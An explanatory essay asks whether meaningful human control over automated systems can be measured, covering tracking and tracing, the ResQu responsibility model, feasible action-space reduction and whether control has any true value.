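# Measuring meaningful human control: whether a ground-truth metric is possible, and what telemetry and perception can show instead

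## What meaningful human control is, and what it would take to measure it

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people remain in control of an automated system, and responsible for it, even when they do not operate it directly. A system meets this requirement when its behaviour responds to the reasons of the people who matter to its use, and when at least one person is rightly answerable for what it does. The term began in debates about weapons, but researchers now apply it to cars, surgical robots, medical diagnosis, content moderation and hiring software. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) proposes a framework for applying it to any autonomous system. Although many people agree that such systems should meet the requirement, there is no accepted way to measure how far a given system does.

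*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with a car that can normally complete a whole trip without help, keeping its lane and detecting and responding to other road users. The driver may take both hands off the wheel but must watch the road throughout and take over when prompted by a message on a screen and a loud sound. The car does not monitor whether the driver is paying attention, and its manufacturer advertises how autonomous it is. Suppose, as an addition to the paper's example, that one evening the car fails to detect a motorcyclist, gives no warning and hits him. The driver is legally responsible, and an investigator has to report how much control the driver had.

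The driver had full control in the sense that the wheel was within reach and would have responded at any moment, but in another sense had very little. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, point out that most driving automation on sale today puts people in this position, with the machine handling steering and speed while the human supervises continuously, and that people who only watch a machine work become less vigilant and react more slowly. The investigator can recover the steering record to a fraction of a second and ask the driver how it felt, but she has no scale for rating how much control the driver had.

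### From weapons to cars

Calvert traces the term to the campaign group Article 36, in 2013, and to a 2015 primer by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. It was then applied to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once launched. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, group the ethical objections to such weapons into three. The first is that robots of the near future will not be able to tell combatants from civilians, or judge proportionate force, as the laws of armed conflict require. The second is that giving a machine control over a person's life and death is wrong in itself, however good the machine. The third is that after a war crime or a fatal accident it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for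 Meaningful Human Control*, takes the purpose of the concept to be avoiding such gaps, so it should specify the right kind of control to ensure that some moral agent is responsible.

The principle of meaningful human control holds that humans, "not computers and their algorithms", should ultimately remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and so morally responsible for them. This is more demanding than the older idea of "a human in the loop", which requires only that a person take part in the process. A person can take part without controlling anything that matters, like the operator Horowitz and Scharre imagined, who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add the operator whose actions do make a difference but who doesn't understand what the system can really do, or who lacks the psychological capacity to respond properly in the circumstances.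 Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so blaming operators like these would be unfair, and a criminal charge might well fail in court.

Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI* describes a NATO research group that found broad consensus that future battlefields need meaningful human control, but differing views on what it means in practice. The group warns against treating it as a simple attribute. A scenario in Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* illustrates one source of the disagreement. A drone predicts that a vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds and requests permission to strike. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left. With one second left the drone fires anyway, and six noncombatants die. The public then argues over whether the operator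 had meaningful human control, which the article calls the wrong question because it looks at the operator alone. The same objection applies to investigating the car crash by looking only at the driver, because engineers, regulators and a marketing department had settled much of what the driver would be able to do long before the motorcyclist appeared.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to supply the missing theory and proposed two conditions that a system must meet. They built on the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, two philosophers of free will who asked what kind of control people need over their actions to be morally responsible for them. Fischer and Ravizza's answer, "guidance control", has two parts: the action must come from a mechanism that responds to reasons, and that mechanism must be the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven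 extended this idea by letting the mechanism include machines, so that a driver and a car together count as the mechanism that acts.

The *tracking condition* requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts in the environment that bear on those reasons. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrate this with a person who always accepts a new job only because the salary is higher. Such a person tracks money but not how interesting the work is. To discover this, an observer would have to see what the person does when the better-paid job is the less interesting one. The same applies to machines. A car tracks its driver's reason for sparing motorcyclists if it brakes when a motorcyclist is ahead and would have driven on had the road been empty, whereas a car that brakes at random may spare the same motorcyclist without tracking that reason.

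The *tracing condition* requires that the system's behaviour can be traced to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. This person need not be at the controls, or even acting at the time. Everyday moral judgement works the same way. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly when he crashes, but people still hold him responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive.

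A system can meet one of the two conditions, tracking and tracing, without meeting the other. Imagine a town shuttle that slows near the school, gives cyclists room and pulls over for ambulances. In the situations it encounters, it tracks the reasons of its passengers, the cyclists and the council. The engineers who built it know that it would cope badly with snow, which the town has not yet had, but they think the operator is responsible for whatever happens on the road. The attendant on board accepts that he will answer for an accident, but he believes the shuttle can handle any weather. Tracing fails because nobody both understands the shuttle's limits and accepts responsibility for what it does, although a passenger could ride it for a year without noticing anything wrong.

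Tracking can also fail when tracing does not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recall a 2016 crash that killed the driver of a car in autonomous mode, after the system misclassified a large white truck as sky. This was a failure of tracking, since everyone concerned had reason to want the car to respond to the truck and it did not. Whether tracing also failed depends on whether someone involved in the car's design or use had understood this weakness and accepted responsibility for putting the car on the road with it.

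Both conditions depend on what "relevant" means. Work on automated driving that Calvert reviews places human reasons on a scale of proximity, from a driver's reasons for handling the vehicle a certain way to the values and norms of a society. These reasons can conflict. For example, a car that won't exceed the speed limit for a driver who is late for a flight responds to the lawmakers' reasons but not to the driver's. Someone has to decide whose reasons count in that situation before anyone can record it as a gain or loss of control.

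Meeting both conditions also does not make a system good. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues stress that people can design and run a system unethically while keeping it firmly under their control. A measure of control, if one existed, would not also measure safety or justice.

### Four properties

Tracking and tracing give engineers a goal but very little guidance on how to reach it. To provide more guidance, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, a group that included engineers, computer scientists, designers and philosophers, proposed four properties that a system under meaningful human control should have.

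The system should have an explicit *moral operating domain* and stay inside it. Car makers already specify an operational design domain, the roads, weather and traffic in which the automation can work. The Delft group adds the question of where and how the system ought to work. A hammer can be used as a weapon, but nearly everyone agrees that it shouldn't be. The domain is much harder to define for a hiring program, because employers and applicants may want different things from it. The group expects the boundaries of such a domain to stay unclear because people disagree about morals, so it calls for deliberation about each context rather than a yes-or-no check.

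People and machine should also have *shared representations*, meaning compatible models of the task, of each other's abilities and limits, and of who is doing what. This fails most clearly when a driver thinks the car is in charge while the car's software treats the driver as in charge.

The relevant people should have sufficient *ability and authority to control* the system. Here the group takes over a rule from earlier work by Flemisch and colleagues on human-machine systems, which one can write as a chain of inequalities:

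$$\text{responsibility} \le \text{control authority} \le \text{ability}$$

Authority is what the arrangement permits a person to do. Ability includes skill, perception, tools and time. Nobody should be responsible for something they have no authority over, or have authority over something they are unable to do. When responsibility exceeds ability, the last person in the chain becomes a scapegoat. The driver in the opening case had the authority to overrule the car by turning the wheel, but may have lacked the ability, because the car gave no warning and the driver had been doing nothing for a long time. A manager who has the final say on every applicant but signs whatever list the software produces is in a similar position.

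Finally, the machine's *actions should be linked to a responsible person*. Anyone who makes a morally weighty decision about the system's design, deployment or use should be aware of their responsibility for it when they make it. It should also be easy to trace any outcome back to the human decisions that led to it, which in practice means that people have to log those decisions.

The group holds that a system completely lacking any of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, but that having all four may not be enough. Each property is a matter of degree and has several dimensions. Improving any of them should bring more meaningful human control, but the group acknowledges that the critical question of how much is enough in a given context remains unanswered.

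This list helps the investigator somewhat. She can ask the manufacturer what roads and situations the car was meant for, and ask the driver what he believed the car could see. She can reconstruct how many seconds he had, and find out who approved the decision not to monitor drivers' attention. But one answer is a document, another a belief, and another a number of seconds, and the Delft group gives no rule for combining them.

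### Ground truth and proxies

You can check a thermometer by putting it in a mixture of ice and pure water. The mixture stays at 0 °C at ordinary atmospheric pressure, so a thermometer that reads 2 °C is two degrees too high. The ice bath provides a *ground truth*, a correct value established independently of the measurement being checked. The independence is essential because two thermometers from the same faulty batch can agree and both be wrong.

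A *proxy* is something measurable that serves as evidence of a quality that one does not measure directly. For example, the number of heavy coats in the street is a decent proxy for how cold it is. Comparing coat counts with thermometer readings on a hundred mornings would show how far the proxy goes wrong and when, perhaps on rainy days or when heavy coats are in fashion. Nobody has yet produced a comparable reference measure for meaningful human control, so anyone who proposes a proxy for it has to argue by other means that it captures the concept. Psychologists call this issue construct validity.

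Two kinds of proxy dominate the research. *Telemetry* is data recorded automatically while a person and a system interact, such as steering forces, reaction times, approvals and overrides. George and colleagues put 24 drivers in a simulator with automation that sometimes steered towards a motorcyclist. Their measurements included how long each driver took to respond and how hard the driver and the automation pushed against each other on the steering wheel. *Perception ratings* are numerical scores users give for how much control, understanding or responsibility they felt. After every automated drive, the drivers in the same study rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle".

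*Safety with Agency* (2025), a study of computer assistance for racing drivers, uses both kinds for a single quality. The assistance is a safety filter, software that can alter the driver's commands before they reach the car. The study defines human agency broadly as the degree of control that the driver has over the vehicle, and turns it into a quantity that a computer can work out at each moment $t$:

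$$\lVert u_t^{\text{human}} - \phi(x_t, u_t^{\text{human}}) \rVert_2$$

Here $u_t^{\text{human}}$ is the driver's command, $x_t$ is the state of the car, and $\phi$ is the filter, which takes both and returns the command the car carries out. The expression is the distance between these two commands. It is zero when the filter leaves the driver's command unchanged and grows as the filter changes it more. The researchers also asked participants how much control they felt they had.

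The formula suits a racing driver, who commands the car all the time. It is a poor fit for the driver in the opening case, who had his hands in his lap and sent no commands to compare with what the car did. Even on the racetrack, the formula covers only part of meaningful human control, because a driver whose commands all go through unaltered scores as fully in control whether or not he understands the car. The formula gives the exact distance between two commands, but that distance is only a proxy for control.

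### Three questions to keep apart

People who ask whether meaningful human control can be measured may be asking any of three questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

One question is whether control has a true value, meaning that there is a fact about how much control the driver had, even if nobody investigates. Temperature has such a value. The quality of a figure-skating performance probably does not, or not to a tenth of a point, although some performances are plainly better than others. The Delft group writes of "more" meaningful human control, which implies that systems can at least sometimes be ranked, but a ranking is much weaker than a quantity with units. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, a doctoral dissertation at Delft, proposes that meaningful human control is "not an end-state"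 and should instead guide design as a principle, which makes it less obvious that there is an amount to measure.

Another question is whether anyone could find out the value, if it exists. The air on a certain hilltop had some exact temperature at noon on a certain day in 1400, but no one will ever know it. A driver's control might be unknowable in the same way, because it depends partly on what he would have done if the car had sounded its alarm two seconds earlier, and no one can rerun that moment to find out.

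The remaining question is whether a given proxy is good enough for a given decision. Counting coats is good enough for deciding whether to wear a scarf, but not for deciding whether a refrigerator is cold enough to store vaccines, even though temperature has a true value. Judges' scores are used to decide skating medals without a true value to check them against. The evidence needed also depends on the stakes. A steering record that justifies redesigning an alarm may be far too weak to justify convicting the driver. George and colleagues themselves warn that drivers may report feeling in control when their real ability to influence the outcome is limited.

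There are four main views on whether and how meaningful human control can be measured. In the first, a suitable mathematical model can compute control from how much a person contributed to what the system did. In the second, there is no true value to measure, because how much control someone had depends on judgements about reasons and responsibility that no instrument can make. In the third, experts would grade the conditions for control, such as a driver's training or the time available to intervene, without measuring control itself. In the fourth, recorded behaviour and users' ratings are used together as proxies, so that each can make up for some of the other's weaknesses.

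## The view that human control can be computed

If control is a person's influence on what happens, it should be possible to calculate it. That influence ranges from none, when automatic approval would produce the same results, to complete, when the person's choices determine every result. Most people fall somewhere in between, and statisticians already have tools for measuring how much one thing depends on another. The answer would not depend on the manufacturer's advertising or the operator's mood, and two investigators with the same records would get the same number.

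*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes such a calculation. It distinguishes role responsibility, the duties for which others hold an operator to account, from causal responsibility, the operator's actual contribution to the outcome. A company can assign role responsibility in a job description without giving the operator any causal responsibility. Douer and Meyer assume that meaningful human control requires a person to have some causal responsibility, so a number for causal responsibility would show how meaningful the person's involvement is.

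### The human share of the uncertainty

The model uses Shannon's entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it. The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A bent coin that lands heads 95 times in 100 has only about 0.29 bits, because anyone who always bets on heads will rarely be surprised, and a coin with two heads has none. For an outcome $X$ whose possible values $x$ have probabilities $p(x)$, the formula is

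$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

*Conditional entropy*, $H(X \mid Y)$, is the average uncertainty that remains about $X$ once you know $Y$. For example, you may be unsure whether the pavement outside is wet, but much less unsure after hearing whether it rained.

Douer and Meyer describe the person and the machine as going through the same stages. Each acquires information about the environment, analyses it and selects an action, and then the system implements one action. The machine's readings of the environment are $Y_1$ to $Y_m$. Its analysis, $Y_a$, is the probability it assigns to each state the environment might be in, and $Y_s$ is the action it selects. The person has matching variables, $X_1$ to $X_m$, $X_a$ and $X_s$, and may see the machine's results before making up their mind. $Z$ is the action that the system finally implements. The human share is then

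$$\text{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y_1, \dots, Y_m, Y_a, Y_s)}{H(Z)}$$

The denominator is the uncertainty about the action for someone who knows nothing about the case. The numerator is the uncertainty for someone who has seen everything the machine did. The model has no other source of noise, so the remaining uncertainty must come from the person. The person's share is 0 if the machine's variables completely determine the action, and 1 if the action is independent of them.

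Here is an illustration, with invented numbers. A program recommends approving half of all loan applications and refusing the other half. A reviewer sees each recommendation and makes the decision, and she departs from 5% of the recommendations of each kind. Out of 1,000 applications, she refuses 25 that the program would have approved and approves 25 that it would have refused, so the final decisions still split 500 to 500. The outcome therefore has 1 bit of uncertainty. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict her decision 95 times in 100, and the uncertainty that remains is

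$$-0.95\log_2 0.95 - 0.05\log_2 0.05 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}$$

Her share is 0.29 divided by 1, or about 0.29. This is much larger than 5% because entropy measures how hard her decisions are to predict, not how many recommendations she changes. If she departed from half of the recommendations of each kind, knowing the recommendation would not help predict her decision, and her share would be 1.

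Douer and Meyer assume that the system is *stationary*, meaning that its probabilities do not change over time, and *ergodic*, meaning that a long enough record of one system reveals those probabilities. A reviewer who is still learning the job, or who gets tired as the week goes on, breaks the first assumption. They suggest repeating the calculation at different times to see whether the value settles, and treating it with caution if the assumptions fail. The value describes the reviewer, the program and the stream of cases together, so it can change even when the reviewer departs from recommendations at the same rate. If the loan program began to recommend approval for 90% of applications and the reviewer still departed from 5% of each kind of recommendation, her share would rise from 0.29 to about 0.49, because the final decisions would have become easier to predict while her departures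 had not.

### A weapon that its operator can always overrule

To demonstrate the model, Douer and Meyer calculated the human share for a simplified autonomous weapon. The weapon detects objects and classifies each one as a target or as "noise", which resembles a target but should not be attacked. One object in five is a target. The operator sees the classification and has her own evidence, such as a camera image when the machine relies on electromagnetic signals. She makes the final decision on every object.

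The operator and the machine each have a sensitivity, which measures how well they can tell a target from noise. It is the distance between the average reading from a target and the average reading from noise, in standard deviations. The calculation assumes that the operator is perfectly rational, knows exactly how good the machine is, and values each outcome as the machine's designers do. Her share then depends mainly on the ratio of the machine's sensitivity to hers.

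| Machine's sensitivity compared with the operator's | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Almost 100% |
| Equal, both low | 60–80% |
| Equal, both high | 40–60% |
| More than double | Below 20% |
| More than triple | Close to 0 |

The operator has the same authority in every row of this table. Moving down the rows, the machine gets better relative to her, so a rational operator defers to it more and her decisions become predictable from its classifications. Douer and Meyer conclude that demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", since an operator with a veto over everything may contribute almost nothing to the results. Their calculation also gives the same share whether the operator must authorise each attack or need only stop the ones she objects to, as the same information flows in both arrangements and the model leaves out time. This omission is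 serious, because an operator who has three seconds before a drone fires by itself is in a very different position from one whose drone waits for permission.

The operator's share recovers if she and the designers disagree about how much evidence is enough to call something a target. In one comparison, the machine was three times as sensitive as the operator. Her share was below 10% when their thresholds were similar, but rose to 40–50% when the thresholds differed by a factor of more than ten. An operator who thinks killing a civilian is far worse than the designers thought should rely less on their machine, even if its sensors are better than her eyes. But her share rises in the same way if she is far more willing to kill civilians than they were.

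All these figures describe an ideal operator. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) then compared computed shares with what real people did and felt.

### Counting the moves a road user has left

In traffic, cars, cyclists and pedestrians move at the same time and affect one another mostly by getting in the way, rarely through a recommendation followed by a decision. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (2023), another paper from Delft, proposes a measure of this effect for a simulated grid world and presents it as a step towards ensuring meaningful human control. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) extends the measure to continuous movement.

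The idea is that if you remove some of another person's options, you are partly responsible for where that person ends up going. An option counts as feasible if it does not lead to a collision within a short period. To find out how many options somebody removed, one has to compare what they did with something else they might have done. For this the researchers use the *move de rigueur*, the move that social, legal or cultural norms lead others to expect. In the simplest version this means carrying on at the same speed in the same direction. Leaving out a tiny term that prevents division by zero, the feasible action-space reduction that road user $i$ imposes on road user $j$ is

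$$\text{FeAR}_{i,j} = \frac{V_j^{\text{expected}} - V_j^{\text{actual}}}{V_j^{\text{expected}}}$$

Here $V_j^{\text{actual}}$ is the amount of feasible action open to $j$ given what everyone did, and $V_j^{\text{expected}}$ is the amount that would have been open if $i$ had made the expected move and everyone else had acted as they did. The researchers limit the result to between −1 and 1.

For example, suppose a pedestrian on a grid can stay where she is or move one to four squares in any of four directions, which gives her 17 possible moves. Say 12 of them would be safe if a delivery robot stood still, as everyone expects it to, but only 9 are safe when it rolls forward. The robot's score is (12 − 9)/12, or 0.25, because it has removed a quarter of her safe moves.

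In one of the simulations by George and colleagues, a robot makes a U-turn across a pedestrian's path and she slows down for it. The robot scores 0.3 towards her. She scores −0.1 towards the robot because slowing down left it more room, which the researchers call courteous. Some results go against intuition. When two agents were on crossing paths, one scored −0.2 by speeding up, because it was soon out of the way, and 0.1 by slowing down, because it blocked the other for longer. The measure also works for agents who pass close to each other without being on a collision course, where traffic engineers' usual "time to collision" is undefined.

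The results depend on which move one takes as expected. In another simulation, one pedestrian walks towards two others, who split up to let him through. Both count as courteous if everyone expected them to hold their course, but if the norm was for everybody to swerve left, the one who swerved right was getting in his way, even though her movement was the same. George and colleagues regard designing acceptable norms as an open problem that needs people from several fields.

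An investigator cannot quite use the present version to calculate how far the car had reduced the motorcyclist's options before it hit him, because it treats everyone as a point that can accelerate in any direction, which suits pedestrians better than cars. Even a version that handled cars properly would treat the car as a single road user, so it would not divide responsibility for the car's movement between the driver and the software. The human share in the ResQu model could in principle divide it, but that requires a long record of similar trips, and she is investigating one crash.

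### The reviewer who rightly agrees

Ines and Tom are two more hypothetical loan reviewers. Ines reads every application in full and works out her own answer before looking at the program's recommendation. Over a year she finds that the program was right every time, so her decisions all match its recommendations. Tom signs whatever the program recommends without opening the file. In both cases, knowing the recommendation is enough to know the decision, so both reviewers have a human share of zero.

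This is the most damaging case for the view that control is computable influence. Ines would have stopped a bad recommendation if one had come up, and Tom would not have. This difference matters to the tracking condition, which concerns how a system would behave if the relevant reasons were different, but the formula contains only the frequencies of what did happen.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to a real cheese factory in Israel with 30 milk containers and found a score of exactly zero. When a sensor indicates that a container has run out of milk, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and gives a false alert, and if the operator acts on it, he ruins whatever milk is left. He can check first by climbing a ladder and looking inside,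 which takes about 15 minutes.

Each container produces 4.8 genuine alerts a day, so any given alert has a 99.975% chance of being correct. The operators estimated that they could judge from memory whether a container was empty and be right nine times in ten. If an operator believes after an alert that the container still has milk in it, the chance that it is empty is still 99.8%. A needless check costs 750 shekels in lost production, and wrongly flushing a container costs 5,040. The expected cost for a doubtful operator is therefore about 748 shekels if he checks and about 11 if he obeys the alert. The best policy is always to obey, and an operator who follows it has a share of zero because he adds nothing to the alert.

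Douer and colleagues then asked five employees about a hypothetical case in which the operator obeyed a false alert and the factory threw away 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator thought the operator in the scenario bore little responsibility, while the shift supervisor, the quality manager and the finance chief held him fully responsible. Five answers are weak evidence, and the researchers call them anecdotal, but they show the kind of blame that the measure is meant to correct.

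The calculation does not depend on whether the operator is passive. A share of zero seems fair if he only presses the button when he gets an alert. But if he had climbed the ladder after every alert in a month when no sensor failed, he would have flushed the same containers, and his share would again have been zero.

A longer record would eventually separate Ines from Tom if the program made mistakes. Suppose it is wrong about one in a thousand applications of each kind, and Ines corrects every error and changes nothing else. Her share is about 0.011. A careless colleague who misreads 5% of the files, and overturns sound recommendations as a result, has a share of 0.29. The careless reviewer scores far higher than the excellent one, and Ines's score will fall as the program improves.

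The problem stems from what philosophers call *causal overdetermination*, where either of two causes would have been enough to bring about the result. Ines and the program reach the same answer separately. The ResQu model counts everything that can be predicted from the machine as the machine's contribution and assigns the remainder to the person. One could just as well reverse the formula and start with Ines. Her decision always becomes the outcome, so knowing her decisions leaves no uncertainty, and the program's share is zero. Starting with the machine makes sense when deciding what a person would add to an existing machine, but much less sense when asking whether Ines was in charge of the loans.

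Feasible action-space reduction has the same weakness. George and colleagues describe two agents who accelerate from opposite sides towards a third standing between them. Together they leave the third agent no safe move, but each scores zero because the other would have caused a collision anyway. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) repairs this by calculating the reduction for groups as well as individuals. In one scene, a robot and a pedestrian block the same two moves of another pedestrian. Neither is credited with any reduction individually, but as a group they are credited with removing two moves. An algorithm then ranks everyone involved, placing agents whose influence depends on others' actions below those others. A similar repair for loans could give Ines and the program joint credit for the decisions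 they agreed on, but it would give Tom the same credit, because his signatures match the program's output just as well as hers do.

Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, come closer to an answer. They wanted a measure for single events, where there are no frequencies from which to calculate entropy, so they looked at the information behind the decision. A rational person could estimate the probabilities from the machine's information alone, from their own observations alone, or from both together. Write $d_{\text{machine}}$ for the distance between the combined estimate and the machine-only one, and $d_{\text{own}}$ for the distance between the combined estimate and the one from the person's own observations, using a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The person's share in forming the information is

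$$\frac{d_{\text{machine}}}{d_{\text{machine}} + d_{\text{own}}}$$

The further the combined estimate lies from the machine's, the more the person's own evidence counted.

In one example, an alarm system reports a dangerous signal. The probability that the signal is real is 72% based on the alarm alone, 1% based on the person's own reading alone, and 8% when the two are combined. The person dismisses the alarm, but the alarm turns out to have been right. The person's share in forming the information was 79%. A further measure compares the expected payoff of the chosen action with that of the best one available. Dismissing the alarm scores 1, the maximum, so by this measure the decision was sound even though it turned out badly.

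This measure handles agreement much better. If Ines's reading of a file and the program's analysis lead to identical probabilities, her share is 0.5. Tom has no evidence of his own, so his share is 0. But someone has to find out who opened the file and what they saw in it. Douer and Meyer calculate what a rational person would have concluded because, they note, one can usually observe only what people did, not the probabilities they had in mind. An investigator can use this measure for the car crash only after establishing whether the driver was looking at the road.

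### Influence without understanding

A reviewer who ignores the program and tosses a coin for each loan application has a human share of 1, the highest possible, because her decisions don't depend on the recommendations. The formula has no term for whether she understands loans, the program or the consequences of a wrong decision. It also has no term for motive. If a hiring program recommends hiring half of the applicants, a manager who overturns 5% of its recommendations to give jobs to his friends has a human share of 0.29, the same as a manager who overturns 5% because she knows something about the applicants that the program does not.

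Neither measure depends on whose reasons the system follows. A robot that cuts in front of a pedestrian to reach an injured child removes as many of the pedestrian's options as one that does so to save two seconds. The choice of a *move de rigueur* reflects someone's view of proper behaviour, but only as a standard of comparison.

The ResQu model also leaves out most of the people whom the tracing condition might identify. Engineers chose the weapon's threshold for calling something a target, and perhaps a commander approved it. Their decisions are counted in the formula as part of the machine. A low share for the operator therefore means that this operator added little to what others had already decided, not that people in general had little control over the weapon.

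*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) instead defines a degree of blameworthiness. It models a decision as the output of a policy applied to the available information, compares it with the decision an optimal policy would have produced, and allows for the burden of deciding. Comparing decisions with a correct answer could help distinguish Ines from her careless colleague, but someone has to supply that answer, which is easier for a milk container than for a loan.

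Defenders of these measures accept most of this. George and colleagues deliberately leave out knowledge and motive. They argue that a person must have causally influenced an outcome to deserve praise, blame or legal liability for it, and that researchers can calculate this influence from observable behaviour before turning to harder questions. They suggest calculating it for a large collection of traffic recordings, then giving the high-scoring interactions to experts, who would consider what each person knew and intended. Douer and Meyer also offer their model as one tool among others. A low share can show that an organisation has kept an operator only to satisfy a regulation, and that it may be about to blame that operator for something the machine did.

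This reply is right about causal contribution in general, but it does not fully defend the ResQu share. Control plausibly requires that a person make some contribution, whereas the formula measures only the contribution that nobody and nothing else makes. As the case of Ines shows, a person can contribute even when that measure is zero. A low share is therefore a reason to look more closely at an arrangement, but it does not prove that nobody was in control. The share is most useful before anything has gone wrong. The managers of the cheese factory could use it to learn that the man at the button adds nothing to the accuracy of the alert, and then either give him a quick way to see into the containers or stop holding him responsible for the milk.

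## The view that there is no true value to measure

A reviewer who decides loans by tossing a coin gets the highest possible score in the ResQu model. Several arguments suggest that no formula can fix this problem, because there is no amount of control, independent of people's judgements, to measure. Few of the people who make these arguments state the conclusion so bluntly, and several go on to assess control anyway. The arguments mostly rule out a single universal metric, or one that uses too little data. Only the argument about whose reasons count could rule out every metric, and only in an extreme form.

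The arguments draw on a distinction between causal and normative control. Causal control is the difference a person's actions make to what happens. Normative control also requires that the person can fairly be held responsible for the result, which takes knowledge of the system and the capacity to respond. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that the law uses both. Tort and strict liability require only a fairly simple kind of causal control, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires normative control. The driver who hit the motorcyclist could therefore have had enough control to owe damages but too little to be guilty of a crime, even if both courts examined the same steering record.

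Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, makes a similar distinction about art. Someone may write dozens of prompts for an image generator and choose the final picture, yet stay within the possibilities the software provided throughout. Cao argues that this person is the author only if their own judgement and reasons shaped how the work developed, and that neither the amount of manual work nor having the final say is enough.

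### A moral threshold

To call control "meaningful" is to judge that a person has enough of it, or the right sort. George and colleagues describe meaningful human control as a normative stance, a position on what control people ought to keep. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini set out to specify what kinds and levels of control people ought to exert over weapons. A recorder can show that a driver had 1.8 seconds to react, but not whether that was enough time to make blaming him fair. Two people who agree about every measurement may disagree about that.

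But people often measure value-laden things. The European Union counts people as at risk of poverty if their household income, adjusted for household size, is below 60% of the national median. With a median of €30,000, the line is €18,000. Somebody chose the 60%, and at 50% the line would fall to €15,000, so a household on €16,000 would no longer count. Once the line is set, though, the number of households below it is a fact that a statistician can get wrong.

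Fairness is similar. Suppose 100 people from each of two towns apply for loans, and 50 from one town and 30 from the other would repay. A program that predicts repayment perfectly approves exactly those 80 people. It is fair if fairness means equal error rates, since it makes no errors in either town, but unfair if fairness means equal approval rates. The bank can measure fairness exactly under either definition, but it can't determine by measurement which definition to adopt.

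Control can therefore be measured even though its threshold is a moral one, but someone has to choose that threshold because no universal one exists. George and colleagues call the concept a normative stance and still see no obstacle to running an experiment on it. Control is harder to measure than poverty in one respect, however. Income had a unit before anyone drew a poverty line, whereas the evidence about a driver's control consists of times, beliefs and signatures, which share no unit. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, say that designers who want a system to track human reasons first need an appropriate unit of measure for identifying those reasons. Choosing a threshold does not supply that unit or settle who gets to choose. A car maker could declare that drivers are in control whenever the wheel is within reach, and every car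 it sold would then meet the threshold.

### Whose reasons count

In the earlier example, a driver is late for a flight in a car that won't exceed the speed limit. Suppose he is 30 km from the airport on a motorway with a limit of 100 km/h, and check-in closes in 16 minutes. The trip takes 18 minutes at the limit and would take 15 at 120 km/h. He presses the accelerator, but the car stays at 100 and he misses his flight.

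Mecacci and Santoni de Sio order the reasons of drivers, lawmakers and others on a scale of proximity. *Proximal* reasons are simple and close in time to what the system does, such as an intention to brake or to steer right. *Distal* reasons are more complex and further away, such as a driver's plan to get home safely and, further still, the norms that a government expresses in its laws. A single movement of the car, such as steering right, can serve several reasons at once: the driver's intention to leave the motorway, her plan to go home, and her wish to be well rested for work the next day.

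As an illustration, they give two rules that a car could follow:

1. Respond to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that remain, respond to the most proximal.

On the way to the airport, the car disregards the driver's intention to go at 120 km/h because it conflicts with the speed limit, which is more distal. The car also disregards his plan to catch the flight, which would require at least 112.5 km/h. It still follows his intention to drive to the airport along this road, and continues at 100 km/h. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio acknowledge that these rules put safety ahead of individual freedom and that other rules could give the driver more say.

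They also tell a story about John, whose car is driving him home when it reaches an accident. John knows he ought to stop but doesn't feel like it, so he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The wheel comes loose in his hands, the pedals stop working, and the car pulls over while a voice orders him to put on his safety vest and help. The car's designers ranked the duty to rescue above both John's immediate intention and his plan to go home. At that moment John has almost no control over the car, but the legislature that imposed the duty has nearly all the control it could want.

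To turn such cases into one score, someone has to decide how much each party's reasons count. Let $d$ be 1 if the car does what the driver wants and 0 if it doesn't, let $l$ be 1 or 0 in the same way for the lawmakers, and let $w$ be the weight of the driver's reasons. A simple score would be

$$S = w\,d + (1-w)\,l$$

On the airport road, the car that keeps to the speed limit scores $1-w$, and a car that obeyed the pedal would score $w$. Keeping to the limit scores higher if $w$ is 0.3 (0.7 against 0.3) but lower if $w$ is 0.8 (0.2 against 0.8). No instrument on the motorway measures $w$. The scale of proximity does not supply it either, because only the order of the reasons on that scale matters. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine a vehicle on Mars that responds about 14 minutes after someone on Earth intends to steer it away from a crater. Despite the delay, that intention is still more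 proximal than any larger plan it serves. The scale can place the speed limit further from the car's behaviour than the driver's wish, but it does not determine how much more or less the speed limit should count.

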